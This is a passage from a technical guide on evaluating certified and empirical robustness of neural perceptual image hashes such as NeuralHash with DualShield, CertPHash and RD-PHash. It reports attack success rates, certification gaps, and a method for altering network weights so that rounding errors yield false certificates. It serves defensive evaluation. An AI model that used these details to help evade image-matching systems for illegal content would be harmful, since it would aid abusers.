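Yang and colleagues also tried to force collisions. For each image, they chose the target with the closest hash and searched for a perturbation that would make the two hashes match.

| Network | Training limit | Forced collisions, MNIST | Forced collisions, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasePHash | None | 100% | 89.75% |
| AdvPHash | 8/255 | 56.99% | 21.73% |
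| CertPHash | 1/255 | 42.56% | 37.48% |
| CertPHash | 8/255 | 21.36% | 18.69% |

The MNIST result for CertPHash trained at 8/255 is hard to reconcile with its certified no-collision rate of 95.41%. The attack forced collisions for 21.36% of digits using perturbations with an L2 norm of only 0.73. An evasion attack with about three times that norm broke none of this network's matches, so the digits altered by the collision attack probably still matched their own references as well as the targets, which the certificate is supposed to rule out.

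One possible explanation is that the verifier's restricted search missed altered copies of other digits. Another is that the certified rate counts pairs of digits, most of which are easy to keep apart, while the attacker picks the closest target. In either case, an evaluator shouldn't present 95.41% as the share of digits protected from forced collisions.

The COCO collision attacks used perturbations with an L2 norm of about 10 to 11, or roughly 25 grey levels per value. The COCO network has no certified no-collision rate, so the attacks give the evaluator an upper bound on its collision resistance, but there is no lower bound.

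### The gap in the DualShield results

NeuralHash with full DualShield has a mean certified radius of 0.2987. The attack budgets range from 40 to 180, or about 134 to about 600 times that radius.

| L2 norm | Certified share (floor) | Share that survived the white-box attack (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | Not tested |
| 40 | 0% | 100% |
| 90 | 0% | 98.3% |
| 180 | 0% | 40.0% |

From just above the certified radius to a norm of 40, none of the 300 pairs has been proved safe and no attack has broken one. At 90, the attack broke five pairs, and the other 295 remain undecided. At 180, at most 40% of pairs can be safe, because the white-box attack broke the rest. That limit may be lower, since the black-box attack evaded 13.3% of matches. If the white-box attack broke none of those pairs, only 26.7% survived both attacks.

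Sun and colleagues take the gap as a sign that current attacks may fail well before reaching the matcher's true worst case. They also describe the certificate as intentionally conservative. The ceiling of 0.2993 set by the number of votes also contributes to the gap.

More noise would raise that ceiling, but certifying a norm of 40 with 5,000 unanimous votes would take noise with a standard deviation of about 13.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Clipping would then turn almost every value fully black or white, whatever the picture showed. Voting over pixel noise therefore can't raise the certified norm enough to close the gap. A different kind of proof might, and stronger attacks could narrow the gap by succeeding with smaller changes.

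The study gives tighter bounds for C-PDNA, the CertPHash imitation of PhotoDNA, without DualShield. Bound propagation certified 98.3% of pairs at a perturbation norm of 0.2, and 17.3% survived the white-box attack at a norm of 40. If both norms use the same scale and image size, at least 81% of pairs first fail at a norm between 0.2 and 40.

### Shifting a picture by one pixel

Moving a picture sideways by one pixel makes almost no visible difference, but it replaces every pixel value with its neighbour's. Suppose neighbouring values differ by five grey levels on average (root mean square). For a 512×512 colour image, the shift then has an L2 norm of

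5/255 × 887 ≈ 17,

or about 58 times DualShield's certified radius. For the certificate to cover the shift, neighbouring values could differ by less than 0.09 levels on average, which is true only of an almost blank image.

Other everyday edits are also far outside the radius. Brightening a picture by one grey level changes it by 3.5 in L2 norm, almost 12 times the radius. Rotating it by 2 degrees moves its corners by about 13 pixels.

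CertPHash's L-infinity certificates have a similar limit. A certificate for 8/255 covers a one-pixel shift only if no two neighbouring pixel values differ by more than eight levels, so a single sharp edge puts the shifted image outside the certificate.

A hash may still recognise all these copies. NeuralHash without DualShield recognised every mildly cropped or rotated copy. Evidence about how a hash handles such edits has to come from tests or from certificates designed for them.

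### Certificates for rotation, blur and other edits

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adapts randomized smoothing to edits controlled by only a few settings, such as an angle or a blur strength. It varies the setting at random, rather than adding noise to every pixel, and takes a majority vote over the results. The certificate therefore covers a range of settings.

A certificate limited to brightness changes can cover much larger changes than DualShield's. Suppose a platform adds the same random amount to every pixel value, with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, and the matcher returns a match all 5,000 times. Ignoring clipping, the usual formula certifies any uniform brightness change of up to about 30 levels. A 30-level change has an L2 norm of about 104, nearly 350 times DualShield's radius. The certificate does not cover any other change, however small.

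The method works best when applying an edit twice is equivalent to applying it once with a different setting. For example, two successive Gaussian blurs are equivalent to one stronger Gaussian blur. Rotation lacks this property in practice because the software must estimate pixel values between the original grid points each time. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) explain that interpolation and rounding effects prevent a direct certificate. Li and colleagues handle rotation by sampling many angles and calculating an upper bound on the interpolation error.

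A verifier can also bound the effect of rotations without a vote. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, which encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines as the angle changes, then passes those bounds through the network as a verifier does for pixel perturbations.

All the published results in the table are for image classifiers. The certified share is the share of images the classifier provably labels correctly over the whole range. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs.

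| Study | Change and range | Images | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Rotation, ±30° | ImageNet | 30.4% |
| Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues | Rotation, ±30° | MNIST | 98% |
| Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues | Rotation, ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 65% |
| Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues | Rotation, ±5° | TinyImageNet | 18% |

*GSmooth* (2022) reports that 67.4% of CIFAR-10 images could be certified against Gaussian blur, 39.7% against rotational blur and 25.0% against defocus blur. The two lower figures are for blurs that, when applied twice, don't combine into a single blur of the same type.

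A low certified share can reflect the limits of the verifier as much as those of the network. For one CIFAR-10 network and rotations of up to 10 degrees, an older verifier never certified more than 23% of images, even when the range was divided very finely. Super-DeepG certified 65% for the same network. An evaluator who had only the older verifier might have concluded that the network handled rotation badly.

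*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes in camera position. For a camera roll of up to 5 degrees, it reports certificates for 69% of CIFAR-10 cases and none for traffic signs. The certified rate is only a lower bound on robustness, so a rate of zero doesn't show that the traffic-sign networks are vulnerable, and 178 of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time. The paper nevertheless treats the result as further evidence that those networks lack robustness.

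Evaluators could use the same methods on perceptual hashes. Super-DeepG works as an extra first layer in auto_LiRPA, the software that Yang and colleagues used for their evasion certificates. An evaluator could add that layer to a CertPHash network and check whether the largest hash distance over a range of rotation angles stays within the match threshold. Cropping would be harder to certify. Enlarging a centred crop to full size in effect scales the picture, and enlarging an off-centre crop also shifts it. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues certify scaling and shifting separately, but not cropping.

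### Rounding errors that invalidate certificates

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, numbers near one million are spaced 0.0625 apart. If a program adds 0.03 to one million and then subtracts one million, the result is 0. A rounding error like this inside a network can change a decision that a certificate guarantees.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for such failures in certified classifiers. Their attack succeeded in over 50% of cases against random linear classifiers and in up to 15% against a neural network.

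Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that the danger of false certificates depends on where the network comes from. For three ordinarily trained classifiers, he found them only at radii of about two millionths or less. At commonly used radii, a search among ordinary image files found none.

He then altered the networks' weights, as a dishonest supplier might, so that each network added very large numbers and then subtracted them. In exact arithmetic, these numbers cancel and the certificates hardly change, but on a real computer they leave large rounding errors. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

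| Images | False certificates found | Share of certificates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

The search could have missed others, so these are minimum numbers.

Rounding is probably a small risk for a platform that trains its own hash, but a platform that downloads a network with certificates attached should check for it. A margin below the match threshold helps. If the threshold is 1,800, a photograph with a worst-case distance of 1,500 can tolerate far more rounding error than one with a distance of 1,799.99. Turning that margin into a guarantee requires calculating how large the rounding error can be for every permitted change, as Murray does for simple networks.

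Voting is less exposed to rounding errors because the votes come from the hash as it actually runs, with rounding. The proof still assumes perfectly Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

### RD-PHash and attack resistance without a certificate

RD-PHash, a defence by Jiang and colleagues, has no certificate but does better than CertPHash in their attack tests. It mixes PDQ's weighted sums with a fixed random rotation before turning them into bits, because most of the sums lie close to the cut-off.

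Suppose a hash has only two sums, 10 and 0.5, and a cut-off of zero. An attacker can flip the second bit by lowering its sum by just over 0.5. A 45-degree rotation turns the sums into about 7.4 and 6.7, so the smallest change that flips a bit is now about 6.7. Flipping both bits takes a change of the same size as before, because a rotation preserves the total of the squares. The defence makes the easiest bits harder to flip by reducing the margin of the safest ones.

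Jiang and colleagues report up to 71% fewer flipped bits than with earlier methods at the same L2 budget. They tested 400 images, half photographs and half AI-generated, at budgets from 1 to 5. According to their presentation, they used one black-box and one white-box attack.

Their results support a narrower claim than "more robust than CertPHash":

- They describe CertPHash's performance only under the black-box attack. For the white-box attack, they compare RD-PHash with the original hashes.
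- They count flipped bits, not evasions. Going from 60 flipped bits to 40 would be a large improvement, but at a threshold of 31 both copies evade the match.
- They don't state the image size at which they measured the L2 norm, so their budgets aren't directly comparable with DualShield's.
- They didn't test forced collisions.

The results also don't contradict CertPHash's certificates, which apply to the network's unrounded outputs, not the number of flipped bits. RD-PHash resisted the tested black-box attack better than the CertPHash imitation of PDQ, but the test doesn't establish either hash's worst case.

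RD-PHash might also be easier to certify than PDQ. The direct proof outlined earlier for PDQ would still work, because rotating the sums doesn't change how far a perturbation can move each one. If fewer sums lie near the median, the proof would cover larger perturbations.

### A complete report for NeuralHash with DualShield

A usable evaluation report begins by stating its test conditions. The study by Sun and colleagues used 512×512 images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a match threshold of 20% of NeuralHash's 96 bits. It also used hardened references and votes over 100 noisy copies. The attacks and certificates used 300 pairs, drawn equally from ImageNet, COCO and AI-generated images.

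Each limit in the last column has 95% confidence and applies to similar images under the same conditions.

| Test | Result | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack, L2 up to 40 | 0.0% | This attack would evade at most 1% of matches |
| White-box attack, up to 90 | 1.7% | Evasion is possible, but this attack would achieve it for at most 3.5% |
| White-box attack, up to 180 | 60.0% | An informed attacker can evade at least 55% |
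| Black-box attack, up to 40 or 90 | 0% at each | This attack, with 1,500 queries, would evade at most 1% |
| Black-box attack, up to 180 | 13.3% | An attacker with 1,500 queries can evade at least 10% |
| Crop that keeps 90% of each side | 26.7% missed | The matcher misses between 20% and 34% of these copies |
| Rotation by 2 degrees | 14.2% missed | The matcher misses between 9% and 21% of these copies |
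| Unrelated pairs | 0 matches in 2,000 | No false matches found, but the sample can't support a rate for a large database |
| Certified radius | Mean of 0.2987 | No pixel change with an L2 norm of up to 0.2 can reverse the majority decision for any of the 300 hardened copies |

The white-box rows need a note that the study doesn't report averaging the attack's gradients over the defence's random noise.

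The last row uses 0.2 instead of the mean radius because a mean doesn't guarantee anything for an individual pair. All 300 pairs had certificates at 0.2.

The miss rates for cropping and rotation may be too favourable. They are consistent with 32 misses for cropping and 17 for rotation among 120 pairs, although the test used 150 images. If the other 30 pairs failed to match even before the edit, the matcher missed 62 of 150 cropped copies, or 41%. The certification test found no such failures among hardened copies, so the report should explain why the rates appear to leave out 30 pairs.

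Images already in circulation need their own rows, because hardening can't protect them.

| NeuralHash with voting only | Result |
|---|---|
| White-box success at 40, 90 and 180 | 43.7%, 76.0% and 94.3% |
| Black-box success at 40, 90 and 180 | 13.7%, 25.0% and 57.0% |
| Certified at an L2 norm of 0.2 | 51.3% |

A platform that mainly looks for known illegal images should base its decision on this table. A photo-sharing service that can harden new pictures may use the fuller results, but it should also report the loss of image quality. For NeuralHash, the average SSIM score between original and hardened pictures was 0.71 to 0.76, depending on the collection.

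### When to test again

Some events affect only the attack results, while others invalidate the certificates too.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The platform changes the match threshold, the hash network or the way it resizes images | Everything |
| The platform changes the noise level or the number of votes | Everything, because both affect the match decision |
| The hash moves to different hardware or lower numerical precision | Certificates, and a sample of every other test |
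| Someone publishes a stronger attack | Attack tests; the certificates remain valid |
| Attackers gain access to the hash or can make more queries | Black-box tests, with the new limits |
| Users start making a new kind of edit | Tests of ordinary edits |
| The platform registers new references | Certificates for those references, and collision tests |
| The database grows or its content changes | Collision tests, with a larger or more suitable sample |
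| An unhardened original of a registered picture appears | Matching, attack tests and a certificate for that copy |

If an attack succeeds inside a certified radius, the platform should retest and also stop relying on the certificates until someone has found the cause. It could be a software fault, a rounding error or one of the rare false certificates that voting allows.
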